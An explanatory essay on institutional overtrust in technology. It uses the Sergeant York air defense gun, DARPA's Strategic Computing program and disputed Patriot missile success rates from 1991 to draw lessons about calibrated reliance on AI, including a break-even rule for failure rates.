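# What overpromised defense technologies teach about institutional trust in AI

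## What does it mean for an institution to trust a technology too much?

Overtrust means relying on a system more than the evidence about its performance supports. A hospital overtrusts diagnostic software if it uses the software to read scans after seeing only a sales demonstration. The opposite error is to refuse a system that works, which can also waste money and lead to deaths. An institution with calibrated reliance avoids both errors by relying on a system only where, and only as much as, the evidence about its performance justifies.

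American weapons programs are useful for studying this problem because they involve very large sums and auditors have documented their failures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to invest more than $2.4 trillion in its costliest weapons, and that its major programs are now expected to take over 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Governments and firms are making similar commitments to artificial intelligence, whose failures engineers understand less well than those of aircraft.

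### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Researchers who study automation distinguish trust from reliance. John Lee and Katrina See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which work on AI still draws on, defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. Beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, which shapes what the person intends to do, but circumstances often prevent them from doing it. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

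People also rely on things they do not trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) rated human experts as more trustworthy than AI but used AI more. They complained that it was terrible at math but kept asking it because nobody else was available at two in the morning.

Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor way to find overtrust. Watching what they do is better but not enough, because, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, seeing that someone accepted a machine's advice doesn't show whether the advice was right. An observer has to compare what the person did with how the machine performed in each case.

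Lee and See give examples of both errors, usually called misuse (trusting too much) and disuse (trusting too little). The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control as it flew the plane into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. One common cause of such accidents is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In paper mills, some operators made the opposite error, rejecting automated controllers and losing their benefits.

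It also matters whether people trust a machine as a whole or function by function. An autopilot may hold altitude well but handle landings badly, and a crew that trusts it equally for both will trust it too much for landings or too little for holding altitude. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for the ability to tell a machine's functions and modes apart.

One definition of overtrust compares trust with what the machine can really do. But a buyer rarely knows that, so it is fairer to judge its decision against the test results, demonstrations and seller's claims it had. By that standard, an army that fields an untested missile has overtrusted it even if the missile happens to work.

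### False promises, immature technologies, failed products and frauds

Critics of a troubled program tend to use these terms as if they meant the same thing.

An immature technology works in part, or works in the laboratory, and needs more development. There is nothing discreditable in that until somebody builds a schedule around it. The Pentagon has a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, meant to produce a prototype or a fielded system within five years. GAO found that 18 of 40 programs entering that route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies. (Engineers grade maturity on a scale of technology readiness levels, from 1 to 9.)

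A false promise is an untrue claim about a system, even if the person making it believes it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes a common pattern in which a program begins with optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will do in tests, the tests reveal deficiencies, and then costs grow, dates slip and planned capabilities shrink. A program can follow this pattern without anyone having lied about the weapon.

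A failed product does not do its job for its intended users. A recent case is the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System, an augmented-reality headset for close combat. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the program produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which fell short of soldiers' needs. The Army will store them, except for some it may use for testing.

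Fraud requires someone to make a claim they know is false in order to get money or approval. Delays and overruns don't prove that anyone knew a claim was false, and most of the well-known disappointments in weapons buying can be explained without fraud.

The remedies also differ. An immature technology may deserve more time and money, which would be wasted on a hopeless product, while fraud should be prosecuted. Overtrust is the buyer's error, and a buyer can make it even when the seller honestly says the technology will probably work.

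### Why institutions are slow to change their minds

An institution that trusts a technology builds it into budgets, contracts, doctrine (the official account of how a force fights) and staffing. Unlike a person, who can switch off a machine they no longer trust, the institution has to reverse each of these commitments, and each takes a different amount of time.

GAO reports that the Pentagon's planning process requires long-range funding commitments before officials fully understand a program's business case. Contracts sometimes also come early, as when the Navy exercised options worth over $3.4 billion for six Constellation-class frigates before it had completed the ship's basic and functional design. In November 2025 it announced that it was ending work on four of them. Commitments in staffing and doctrine are harder to put a dollar figure on. Instructors teach the new system, mechanics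 train on it, and planners write it into operations and stop maintaining the alternative.

Other equipment also comes to depend on the system. In April 2026 the Space Force terminated OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites, after more than 13 years of development and more than $7 billion. Without OCX, operators currently cannot fully use the advanced capabilities of satellites already in orbit.

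People in an institution mostly trust a technology because others there have already judged it trustworthy. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), an expert committee's study for the US Air Force, describes how flight crews accept a new aircraft from "a position of explicit trust". The Air Force's testers earned that trust over some 70 years. Pilots do not inspect the aircraft's design themselves, and no large organization could use complicated machinery if every user had to. But when crews rely on earlier judgments, a mistake in those judgments affects every crew at once, and the crews have little reason to look for it.

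The slowness also hurts good systems. Delays to the KC-46 tanker aircraft have helped force the Pentagon to spend billions keeping 40- and 50-year-old equipment, such as the KC-135 tanker, in service. That money could have gone toward fixing the replacements. GAO counts this spending as waste, just as it does the headsets in storage.

### The path of a weapon, and where it gets expensive to turn back

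Research comes first, and most of it never leads to a weapon. After that, a large program goes through the formal stages set out in the Department of Defense instruction *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020). A senior official reviews the program at each "milestone" and decides whether it may continue. The Pentagon began overhauling its purchasing system in November 2025, but the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* still lists the November 2021 version of this instruction as the latest.

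| Stage | What happens | What opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Solution analysis | Analysts compare alternatives and choose a concept | Agreement to look for a new system |
| Technology maturation | Contractors, normally several in competition, demonstrate the risky technologies | Milestone A |
| Engineering and manufacturing development | Engineers finish the design, build it and test it | Milestone B |
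| Production and deployment | A factory builds a small first batch, military users test it, and full-rate production follows if the results are acceptable | Milestone C |
| Operations and support | Units use and maintain the weapon, and eventually dispose of it | Delivery of the first systems |

Milestone B is the point after which a Pentagon program becomes expensive to stop. Before it, the Pentagon pays for studies and demonstrations, and loses only those if it stops. At Milestone B, the reviewing official must find that the program has reduced its risks enough to support "a commitment to design, development and production". The official also fixes the program's baseline and approves the size of the first production batch. For the largest programs, the money must already be in the Pentagon's multi-year spending plan. After this point, stopping means breaking contracts and admitting that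 the plan was wrong.

A program then enters production at Milestone C. Funding to buy the system, rather than develop it, typically starts after that, although the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that some programs receive it sooner, for instance to order components that take a long time to make. Ship and spacecraft programs have even fewer chances to turn back. Building one purely for testing would cost too much, so a program may combine Milestones B and C, test the first one built and then put it into service.

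### Two kinds of testing

The contractor and the program run developmental testing to find faults and check the design against its specifications. In operational testing, ordinary users try the system under realistic conditions to see whether it does the job, since a radio that meets every requirement in its contract can still be useless to a tired soldier wearing gloves.

For aircraft, the National Academies describe a strict traditional order. An aircraft that fails developmental testing returns to the designers. One that passes moves to operational testing, and if it fails there it goes back to developmental testing. Only after passing both does it reach operational units. (Live-fire testing is a separate exercise that examines how well a system configured for combat survives attack and how well it destroys its targets.)

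According to GAO, the Pentagon has traditionally run its initial operational tests on weapons from the first production batch. Users get some earlier trials during development, and for the largest programs an independent test office reports on effectiveness before full-rate production can start. Still, the most realistic evidence arrives after Milestone C, and often years after Milestone B. By then the institution has a budget, a contract and a working factory, all of which make it harder to act on a bad result.

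### A break-even rule

How good does a system have to be before relying on it makes sense? Suppose each correct use gains *g*, each failure costs *c*, and not using the system gains nothing. If the system fails in a fraction *p* of uses, the average result per use is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pc*. That is positive only when

$$p < \frac{g}{g+c}$$

If each correct use of a system gains 1 unit and each failure loses 200, relying on it is worthwhile only when it fails in fewer than 1 in 201 uses, or about 0.5%. At a failure rate of 0.4%, a thousand uses gain 996 units and lose 800, for a net gain of 196. At 1%, they gain 990 and lose 2,000, so even a system that is right 99% of the time produces a net loss of 1,010.

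The threshold depends heavily on how much harm a failure does. If a failure does only 4 units of harm, say because a clerk will catch the mistake and redo the work, relying on the technology is worthwhile at any failure rate below 20%.

The break-even failure rate also depends on the alternative. If the existing method yields *v* per use instead of nothing, the condition becomes *p* < (*g* − *v*)/(*g* + *c*). A dependable existing method that yields 0.8 units lowers the break-even rate to about 0.1%. A bad one that does the same job at the same stakes but fails 5% of the time loses an average of 9.05 units per use, so the new system is worth adopting at any failure rate under 5%. This holds only if the job has to be done, because doing nothing is better than using either method at a failure rate near 5%.

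The National Academies reason similarly, though without algebra. They say that how much testing is enough depends on factors such as urgency, risk and opportunity cost, and that users will always judge an AI system against the performance they had before it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), which concerns people seeking health information from civilian chatbots, likewise treats appropriate reliance as dependent on the task and the available alternatives, and rejects maximum trust as a goal.

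But the rule averages gains and losses over many uses, so an institution that could not survive a single failure should demand a better rate than the formula gives.

### When nobody knows how the system fails

A failure mode is a particular way a system goes wrong, together with the conditions that cause it. When engineers don't know a system's failure modes, they don't really know *p* or *c*.

A system might fail in 0.1% of ordinary uses and always fail in some condition that the tests never included. The test results would be the same however common that condition is in real use. If it makes up 0.1% of real use, the overall failure rate is about 0.2%, which is below the 0.5% threshold. If it makes up 2%, the overall rate is about 2.1%, roughly four times the threshold.

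The harm from a failure is just as uncertain. Flight training covers an aircraft's expected critical failures and how to respond when cockpit instruments show degraded performance, which makes those failures less harmful. Nobody can train for a failure that nobody has imagined, and there may be no warning light for it. It may also affect every copy of the system on the same day. If a failure does 2,000 units of harm instead of 200, the break-even rate drops to 0.05%.

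The National Academies committee said that deployed AI models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. It proposed replacing yes-or-no trust with "justified confidence", which users build from direct evidence. It expected good performance on low-consequence tasks to give users more confidence on more serious ones. That inference is sound only to the extent that the tasks are alike, because a system can build a long, clean record on easy work without ever meeting the conditions that matter in more serious work.

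Even so, refusal is not a safe default. If the system with the hidden condition has an overall failure rate of 2.1%, the worse case, using it is clearly worse than doing nothing. But it is still better than an existing method that fails 5% of the time at a job somebody has to do, and each month spent waiting for more tests keeps that method in use.

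## Why do military buyers commit to systems before they work?

In 1977 the US Army had good reasons not to wait for a perfect antiaircraft gun. Its existing one, the 20-millimeter Vulcan, could not stop Soviet jets or attack helicopters and was too slow to keep up with the new M1 tank. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war the Army had also seen the Soviet ZSU-23-4, a mobile gun with four cannons aimed by radar and computer. Major Michael Ditton describes the Army's thinking in a case study for a Department of the Army (1988) legal journal. New weapons normally took 10 to 15 years to reach production, but the Army allowed seven for this one, which it called the Division Air Defense gun, or DIVAD, and later the Sergeant York.

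### The Army's plan for going faster

GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) describes the Army's plan for developing the gun. Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics would spend 29 months building rival prototypes, while the Army supervised them only by holding a two-day design review each quarter and reading their reports. The Army set 12 firm requirements and let the companies trade away any of 43 others to cut costs (Ford dropped night vision). The winner of a short "shootoff" would start manufacturing the gun before finishing its development.

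Concurrency means starting production before development and testing are finished. It saves years if the design is nearly right, but if the design is wrong, engineers have to fix the systems already built as well as the design itself.

The Sergeant York schedule had a lot of overlap between testing and production. The Army originally planned to decide on production in October 1980, before finishing the "check test" of whether the winning design had corrected the faults found in the shootoff. It planned to sign the contract for the last 338 or so of its 614 guns in October 1982, three months before tests of the first production guns were due to end.

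The Army knew the risks and took precautions. Both companies had to use proven components, so Ford put Swedish 40-millimeter cannons and a radar from the F-16 fighter on an existing tank chassis. The Army negotiated fixed prices, which it expected to help save $1 billion. It also got a warranty that made the contractor pay to fix design faults. Most weapons contracts at the time covered only bad workmanship.

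A similar strategy worked for another weapon. The Army fielded the Multiple Launch Rocket System just over six years after starting it, only four months late, while seven large Army weapons bought in the conventional way took nearly 12 years on average. GAO thought the rocket launcher was easier to develop because it needs no radar and does not fire at moving targets. The launcher's schedule also left time for a final operational test before full-rate production, which the original Sergeant York schedule did not.

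### From the shootoff to the cancellation

The prototypes that arrived in 1980 were much less finished than the Army had expected. The Army cancelled a planned 30-day demonstration and started the shootoff late. Both guns showed many shortcomings. In January 1980, GAO had advised the Army to develop both further before choosing, but the Pentagon replied that durability tests were unlikely to show a difference between them. The Army chose Ford in May 1981, although by most accounts General Dynamics' gun had scored 19 hits to Ford's nine.

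Ford's contract gave the Army three yearly options, starting in May 1982, to buy 50, 96 and 130 guns at prices agreed in advance. Each option came due on a calendar date, whether or not the gun had passed any test.

The check test began in November 1981. Connor (1984), a senior GAO official testifying to the Senate, said the test indicated that Ford had not corrected the faults found during the competition, which the contract required it to do. Army and Pentagon officials still supported production, arguing that the gun met most of its performance requirements and had made enough progress. They exercised the first option in May 1982.

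The Army had also planned a seven-month test of reliability and durability. Ford tried three times to show that its prototype was ready. On the last attempt, which included a 50-mile road test, the radar fire control was unreliable and the ammunition feed did not work properly. In a cold chamber, the gun's computer behaved erratically below 25 degrees Fahrenheit and the hydraulics leaked. The Army's test agencies canceled the seven-month test because they judged the prototype unfit for it. Pentagon officials blamed wear from constant testing and said the prototype lacked features the production model would have. The project manager and Ford then ran a smaller test themselves.

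GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) came out that January, before the second option was due. It recommended that the project manager's assessment of the smaller test go to the Under Secretary of the Army before the Army exercised the option. It also recommended against the Pentagon using the strategy on another weapon until someone could evaluate how it had worked on this one. The Army went ahead with the second option, bringing its order to 146 guns at a combined target price of about $789 million.

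Ford delivered the first production gun in March 1984, about five months late. By then the Pentagon was losing patience, and its research chief told the Army not to use the third option without solid test results. The Army's five-day "limited test" in July was inconclusive. In September, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger removed the gun's production money from the 1985 budget and put off further orders until the Army had tested it properly.

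That same month Connor told senators about an earlier durability test. The plan had been to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles, but testers fired about 3,600 rounds and drove less than 300 miles. The data sheet sent to Congress mentioned only that there were fewer events than planned.

The most telling tests ended in mid-1985. In the developmental test, under controlled conditions, the gun met or exceeded 141 of 163 contract specifications, or about 87%. Army evaluators considered seven of the misses particularly significant. The operational test, with soldiers in simulated combat, turned up further problems with availability and repair. GAO gives these figures for the two tests:

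| Measure | Required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Hours between failures, power and actuation system | 260 | 36 |
| Hours between failures, whole gun | 37 | 21 |
| Share of time available for operations | 90% | 64% at best; 33% counting delays for supplies and administration |
| Average repair time | 0.5 to 1 hour, depending on the level of repair | 2 hours |

The Army had decided that the Sergeant York gun would count as effective in the operational test if the troops it defended lost 27% to 36% less to air attack than troops defended by the Vulcan. The testers ran 51 valid half-hour trials, and analysts disagreed about the result. One Army center gave more weight to the gun's roughly 1,200 chances to engage an aircraft, and found it ineffective. A second Army agency dropped some trials in which it thought the aircraft posed no threat, and found that the gun had met the standard. The Army's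 official position was that the gun was significantly better than the Vulcan but ineffective against hovering helicopters.

The verdict seems to have become more favorable as it moved up the chain of command. The Pentagon disputed that interpretation, telling GAO that the first assessment was a quick look and that the later ones used more and better data.

Evaluators from the new independent test office reviewed the same data and agreed that the gun improved on the Vulcan. But they found that it spent too much time under repair and did not adequately protect friendly forces. Helicopters had fired from beyond its range. Weinberger accepted their evaluation and cancelled the program on August 27, 1985.

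GAO's 1986 report confirms that Ford had delivered 64 of the 614 planned guns, and that all 614 would have cost $4.04 billion. It doesn't give the total the Pentagon had spent. The usual figure of $1.8 billion comes from the press. Time reported it, for 65 guns, and so did the Los Angeles Times editorial *Shooting Down a Loser*. In *The Sergeant York gun*, the engineering journalist John Adam (1987) put the total at $1.9 billion.

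### The latrine fan

Most people who have heard of the Sergeant York know it from the story that the gun attacked a toilet. Gregg Easterbrook told the story in Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984), crediting Michael Duffy of the trade paper Defense Week. In his version, the gun "locked on to a latrine fan" during a test, and Ford officials then called Duffy to ask him to write "building fan" or "exhaust fan" instead. If Ford did make that call, something like the incident probably happened.

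The Los Angeles Times attributed the fan story to congressional investigators and added that the gun had presumably blown the fan to bits. The Christian Science Monitor joked in *Scrapping the York gun* that the weapon had threatened latrines more than aircraft. But Ditton, writing for Army lawyers three years later, had no source for the story except Easterbrook, and GAO's account of the tests does not mention it. Adam warned that some published stories about the gun might not be true, citing the fan story and a tale of the turret swinging toward a stand full of officers.

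At least one popular story was wrong. After the Army released film of the tests in 1985, some reporters concluded that it had packed the target drones with explosives to fake hits. Ditton cites an eyewitness who said the range safety officer blew up the drones only after the gun had hit them and knocked them out of control.

The fan is best treated as an unproven anecdote. The case against the gun is strong enough without it.

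### Strategic Computing

In 1983, while Ford was struggling to build its first production gun, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, began Strategic Computing, a program to create machine intelligence. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the program as an effort to advance chips, processing speed, computer architecture and AI software all at once. DARPA had spent over $1 billion on it by 1993.

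According to *Computer technology*, a review of the program's history in Issues in Science and Technology, the program promised three applications, each for a particular service. The Army would get robotic vehicles, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" to help in the cockpit, and the Navy software for managing a battle.

Both the Autonomous Land Vehicle (the program's Army application) and the pilot's associate fell well short of the integrated intelligent systems DARPA wanted, and the agency ended up backing separate work on problems such as vision, speech and planning. But the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits the vehicle with the next major advance in outdoor autonomous mobility. The program also supported new kinds of computer, including the Connection Machine, which ran very many simple processors in parallel. *ARPA and SCI*,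 another review of the program's history, judges the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature.

DARPA had promised too much, but its mistake cost much less than the Sergeant York. It had paid for research, some of which was useful later, and it had no assembly line to keep busy or army waiting for delivery.

### Why the optimism paid

Concurrency harmed the Sergeant York program partly by putting officials under time pressure. The Army had ordered all 146 guns before Ford delivered the first one. Each contract option offered a good price for a limited time, and GAO found that this pressed officials to stay on schedule even when they knew about the technical problems. Army officials said openly that they would lose the favorable prices if they waited. The fixed prices did hold down costs, which GAO called a significant achievement, but they also made it expensive to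 pause to examine the evidence.

The evidence was scarce anyway. Joseph Sherick, the Pentagon's Inspector General, told the Senate in 1984 that the strategy had "afforded minimal test information to the Government". He also found that the board that approved production in May 1982 had seen developmental test data presented as if it came from operational tests. The complete data arrived that November, six months after the approval.

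Sherick wanted officials to better understand how a weapon was likely to perform. Acquisition Talk's *Prediction problems in the acquisition process* (2019) objects that confidence in predictions leads officials into concurrency, the overlap of development and production. If they approved production only after thorough operational testing, they wouldn't need to predict anything.

That is right about the Sergeant York, but as a general rule it would also have delayed the rocket launcher for little benefit. GAO more modestly advised the Army to assess the technical risks at the start, slow down if development fell behind, and test enough before initial production to find any major shortcomings. The Pentagon agreed, but replied that its guidance on assessing risk already said much the same. It said it had made "a conscious decision" to use a different strategy, so a lack of rules was clearly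 not the main problem.

**Requirements.** The contract's requirements were also a poor test of whether the gun would work in combat. Ford's warranty covered the specifications, which testers checked under controlled conditions, but not the gun's ability to protect troops in battle. If the gun had met every specification and then failed in combat, Ford would have owed nothing. The specifications called for hitting targets up to four kilometers away, but by 1985 Soviet helicopters could attack from six, which Weinberger gave as a reason for cancelling the program. According to the Department of the Army case study, senior officers later disowned some of the requirements, including an eight-second reaction time, as unrepresentative of modern combat.

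Using proven components reduced the risk of failure less than the Army had hoped, because nobody had shown that they worked together. The F-16's radar found targets by their movement, so it had trouble with hovering helicopters. The computer could not predict where a dodging aircraft would go next. The old tank chassis had half the horsepower of the M1 it was meant to follow, and it carried a turret ten tons heavier than its original one.

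**Money.** Ditton's budget breakdown lists $227 million for developing the gun and almost $3 billion for buying it, about 13 times as much. Ford stood to earn far more from production than from research, and the Army office in charge stood to run a much larger program. Easterbrook, a hostile critic, argues that procurement generals measured their status by how much they spent, but he gives no direct evidence. His account of Congress is more specific. When a representative tried to kill the program in June 1983, five colleagues defended it. One chaired the procurement subcommittee. The other four represented the district where Ford assembled the gun, the suburbs of the city where Westinghouse built its radar, the area that made its chassis, and the city next to the base where the Army would station it.

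Researchers respond to the same incentive. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) says that Robert Kahn, who conceived the DARPA program, saw it as a source of patronage for his professional community and developed a political rationale for it. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* says that the engineer who helped outline the three applications chose ones that Kahn's research was likely to make possible and that would interest the military services. This is a reasonable way to pay for basic research, but the promise of a robot vehicle was partly a way to sell that research, and a buyer who took it as a forecast would have been misled.

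Program managers have reason to fear bad test results, but a lack of results can also threaten their funding. In 1978 the Sergeant York's program manager warned that the hands-off strategy might leave him without enough information to justify his budget. Partly because it did, the Army lost its first year of production money, which delayed the production decision by 18 months. The Army then lost the money for 1985 because of poor results and a lack of realistic testing.

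It is harder to show that anyone hid results to protect the budget. Callers to a Pentagon hotline alleged that the Army had withheld information from the board and overstated the gun's lethality by 300%. Sherick's office confirmed optimistic assumptions and some overstatement. But according to Connor, at least part of the poor reporting to Congress occurred because several Army groups tested each weapon and reported separately, and nobody was responsible for drawing an overall conclusion from the results.

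By 1984 the Army's chief of staff, General John Wickham, was arguing that "we're stuck with it" because stopping would waste the $1.5 billion already spent. Easterbrook answered that this money was gone whatever the Army did next. He was right, but Wickham's argument evidently still persuaded some people.

The clearest example of a staged demonstration is the limited test of July 1984. According to Easterbrook, the target was a drone helicopter fitted with a device that strengthens its radar echo. He writes that the gun could not find it until the Army added three more of these devices. Army officers said they were imitating the larger Soviet helicopters, but an unnamed Pentagon radar expert told Easterbrook that the amplification was many times what that required, and called the test a fraud. The exact results were classified, so outsiders cannot settle the argument. Even if the Army's explanation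 is right, the test could show little about how the gun would perform against an ordinary helicopter in battle. GAO called the test inconclusive because the conditions were unrealistic and the sample was too small.

DARPA had a milder version of the problem. Roland and Shiman title one section of their chapter on the land vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". A team that has to impress visitors on a fixed date will naturally work on whatever makes the demonstration go well, which may not be what the research needs most.

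Urgency was the Army's best argument, and it was sincere. The Pentagon later acknowledged that going into production had been risky, but said that known remedies, cost savings and the urgent need for a new gun outweighed the risks. An urgent threat makes waiting more dangerous, but it has no effect on whether the gun works.

Rushing the Sergeant York did not save much time. At cancellation, the Army expected the first unit to be ready in March 1987, ten years after the program started and about three and a half years late. That would still have been faster than the 12-year average for conventional programs, but only because the Army had skipped an early stage of development. Measured from the start of engineering development, the Sergeant York would have taken 9.3 years, compared with 7.7 for the conventional weapons. GAO could not say how much of the delay came from the Army's strategy and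 how much from the difficulty of the job.

"A decision to cancel what is basically an ineffective system doesn't eliminate the need," Weinberger said. Three years later, according to Ditton, the Army still had no new air defense weapon.

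## How did the Patriot missile's reputation outrun the evidence in 1991?

Unlike the Sergeant York, the Patriot missile saw combat, but the Army still misjudged it after weeks of firing it at real targets. On February 15, 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Raytheon factory that made the Patriot that it had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scud missiles it engaged, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992). *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review that began with a panel of the American Physical Society, reports that the official rate fell from 96% in March 1991 to 69% that May and 59% in April 1992. The fighting had ended before the first of those figures came out, so the rate fell only because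 the Army changed its scoring.

The Patriot began as an antiaircraft weapon. In the late 1980s the Army adapted it to attack short-range ballistic missiles too, but when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 there were only three PAC-2 missiles, the version with a warhead and fuse designed for that job. In *Operation Desert Storm*, testimony to Congress on GAO's behalf, Davis (1992) says that within a week the Army and its contractor had changed the software to cope with Iraq's version of the Scud, which flew faster than the Soviet missiles the Patriot's designers had planned for. Davis adds that about 600 PAC-2 missiles were in the region by the end of January 1991.

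According to the Army, every engineering test of the PAC-2 against missile targets had succeeded. But the Iraqis had lengthened their Scuds to extend their range, and the modified missiles tended to break up as they fell, so the warhead corkscrewed down ahead of a stream of debris. Colonel David Heebner, who commanded the American Patriots in Israel, told Congress that his crews had trained against a fastball but got "a system that threw a knuckle ball."

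### What counted as a success

The Army scored engagements, where an engagement meant firing one or more Patriots at a single Scud, whatever the result. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that about 80 Scuds came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia, and that Patriots engaged about 44 of them, 28 over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel.

*Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), written for the Congressional Research Service, describes the Army's three scores. A "warhead kill" meant the Patriot had destroyed the Scud's warhead or turned it into a dud. A "mission kill" meant it had pushed the Scud off course, with no significant damage in the defended area. "No kill" meant a large explosion on the ground that did significant damage. Hildreth objected that these categories left no room for probable or doubtful cases.

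At a House hearing in April 1992, Major General Jay Garner cut the Army's claimed success rate for the Patriot from more than 80% to 70% in Saudi Arabia, and from 50% to 40% in Israel, as Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold* reported. The lower rates amount to about 20 successes in 28 engagements in Saudi Arabia and about 6 in 16 in Israel. The total is 26 successes in 44 engagements, which is the official 59%. About 22 of the 26 were warhead kills.

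Davis points out that the score ignored damage from falling fuel tanks, the number of Patriots it took to stop each Scud, and shots at targets that did not exist. Israeli assessors were stricter, counting any explosion on the ground as a failure. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* reports that at least 45% of the 158 Patriots were fired at debris or false targets.

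Crews and television viewers understandably thought the missile was hitting nearly everything. A Patriot of that generation exploded near its target, or blew itself up after a set delay if it found none, and either way it produced a flash in the sky. The crew's screen showed a "probable kill" when the missile detonated at about the right time. But the Patriot office's chief engineer told GAO that the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which it could do any harm, and the computer would still record a kill.

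### The missing records

Better evidence could only have come from recordings or from the ground. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that the Patriot had no built-in data recorder. American commanders refused to use portable recorders because they feared that one might shut the system down unexpectedly, while Israeli commanders used them on the batteries they controlled. Without a recorder, a crew could save radar data only by pressing a button to print it during an attack. Hildreth found printouts of any kind for only about a fifth of the warhead kills the Army claimed.

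For evidence from impact sites in Saudi Arabia, the Army relied heavily on one engineer, who spent 24 days there in February and March 1991. He reached the sites days or weeks late, often after someone had filled the crater and removed the debris, and his draft report covered only about a third of the Saudi engagements. He assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless somebody had found damage, although some units had never looked for any and many of the Scuds had come down in the desert, the sea or thinly populated areas.

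The Army's other main source was a spreadsheet that an officer had compiled from telephone calls to keep himself and his colleagues up to date. In several entries, Patriot crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The officer told GAO that he had never intended the spreadsheet to be used to analyze performance.

Garner argued that this had been a war, not a test range, and that the Army had collected the best data it could. That excuses the poor data, but it doesn't justify publishing a success rate based on them. The scorers also had an interest in the result. They were nine officials from the Patriot Program Office and related Army offices, with help from Raytheon, which the Army had paid $520,000 for analysis by the time of the hearing.

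### Nine percent of what?

After the Army revised its claims, GAO reviewed the cases in which the Army had the most confidence. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992), which shares its main title with Davis's testimony, found strong evidence of a destroyed target in about 9% of cases. Such evidence included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or radar data showing a Scud slowing sharply amid debris. In another 16%, the evidence was weaker, such as tracking data that put a Patriot close to a Scud.

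The published summary of that report gives the 9% as a share of Patriot "launches" in one sentence and of "engagements" in another. Engagements is correct. Sullivan and colleagues explain that the Army had high confidence in about 11 warhead kills, and that GAO found strong evidence for about four of them. Those four are 9% of the 44 engagements, and the other seven are 16%. Nine percent of the 158 missiles fired would be about 14 kills, not four.

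The 9% is the share of engagements with good evidence of success, but people often misquote it as the Patriot's success rate. With so little data, some real hits would have left no proof. GAO subtitled its report "Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed".

Hildreth was harsher, finding credible enough data at every step, from the Scud's launch to the damage on the ground, for only one of the Army's claimed warhead kills. He allowed that the Army might yet prove its case. The House committee concluded that there was little evidence the Patriot had hit more than a few Scuds, and that administration and Raytheon representatives had misled Congress and the public. It also thought that many of the people who made the claims, including Bush and General Norman Schwarzkopf, probably did not know they were false.

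### Measuring a miss from news footage

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had started much of this argument by comparing damage in Israel before and after the Patriots arrived. He found no sign of improvement. He then examined tapes from television crews. In *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War*, Postol (1992) told the House committee that he had seen about 25 clear misses and that the true interception rate could be well under 10%, possibly zero.

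He compared the Patriot to a flying shotgun. Its warhead threw out about 1,000 pellets, which spread as they traveled, so the odds of hitting a Scud fell quickly beyond 5 or 10 meters. A Scud 100 meters away was 100 times less likely to be hit than one 10 meters away.

News cameras cannot measure anything that fine. They record 30 frames a second, and a Scud high in the atmosphere moves about 70 meters between frames. But a camera that cannot confirm a hit can still reveal a very large miss. Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, used the Scud's own movement as a ruler. Suppose it appears to jump a distance *J* from one frame to the next, and that it is *N* jumps from the Patriot's fireball in the first frame that shows the fireball. The Patriot may have exploded up to one frame earlier, so the true miss was at least

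$$(N-1)J$$

Filming from an angle makes *J* look shorter than it is, which makes this minimum more conservative. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only if *N* was 3 or more. With a jump of 70 meters, that means a miss of at least 140 meters.

Analysts who reviewed footage of the engagements counted 24 clear misses in 32 intercept attempts. In the other eight, the fireball hid the Scud, so they looked for later evidence, such as the Scud continuing to the ground and producing a flash there. After adding some less complete footage, they scored 29 engagements (up to two of which may be duplicates) and found 28 failures, one unresolved case, and no destroyed warheads. The Army's reported success rate of 59% allowed for only 18 failures in the whole war, so the two counts contradict each other even if Patriots succeeded in every unfilmed engagement.

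In his testimony Postol had also worked out the odds. If three Patriots went after each Scud and together stopped 80% of them, each missile needed a hit probability of 1 − 0.2^(1/3), or about 0.42. The chance of seeing one hit and 25 misses in 26 attempts would then be

$$26 \times 0.42 \times 0.58^{25}$$

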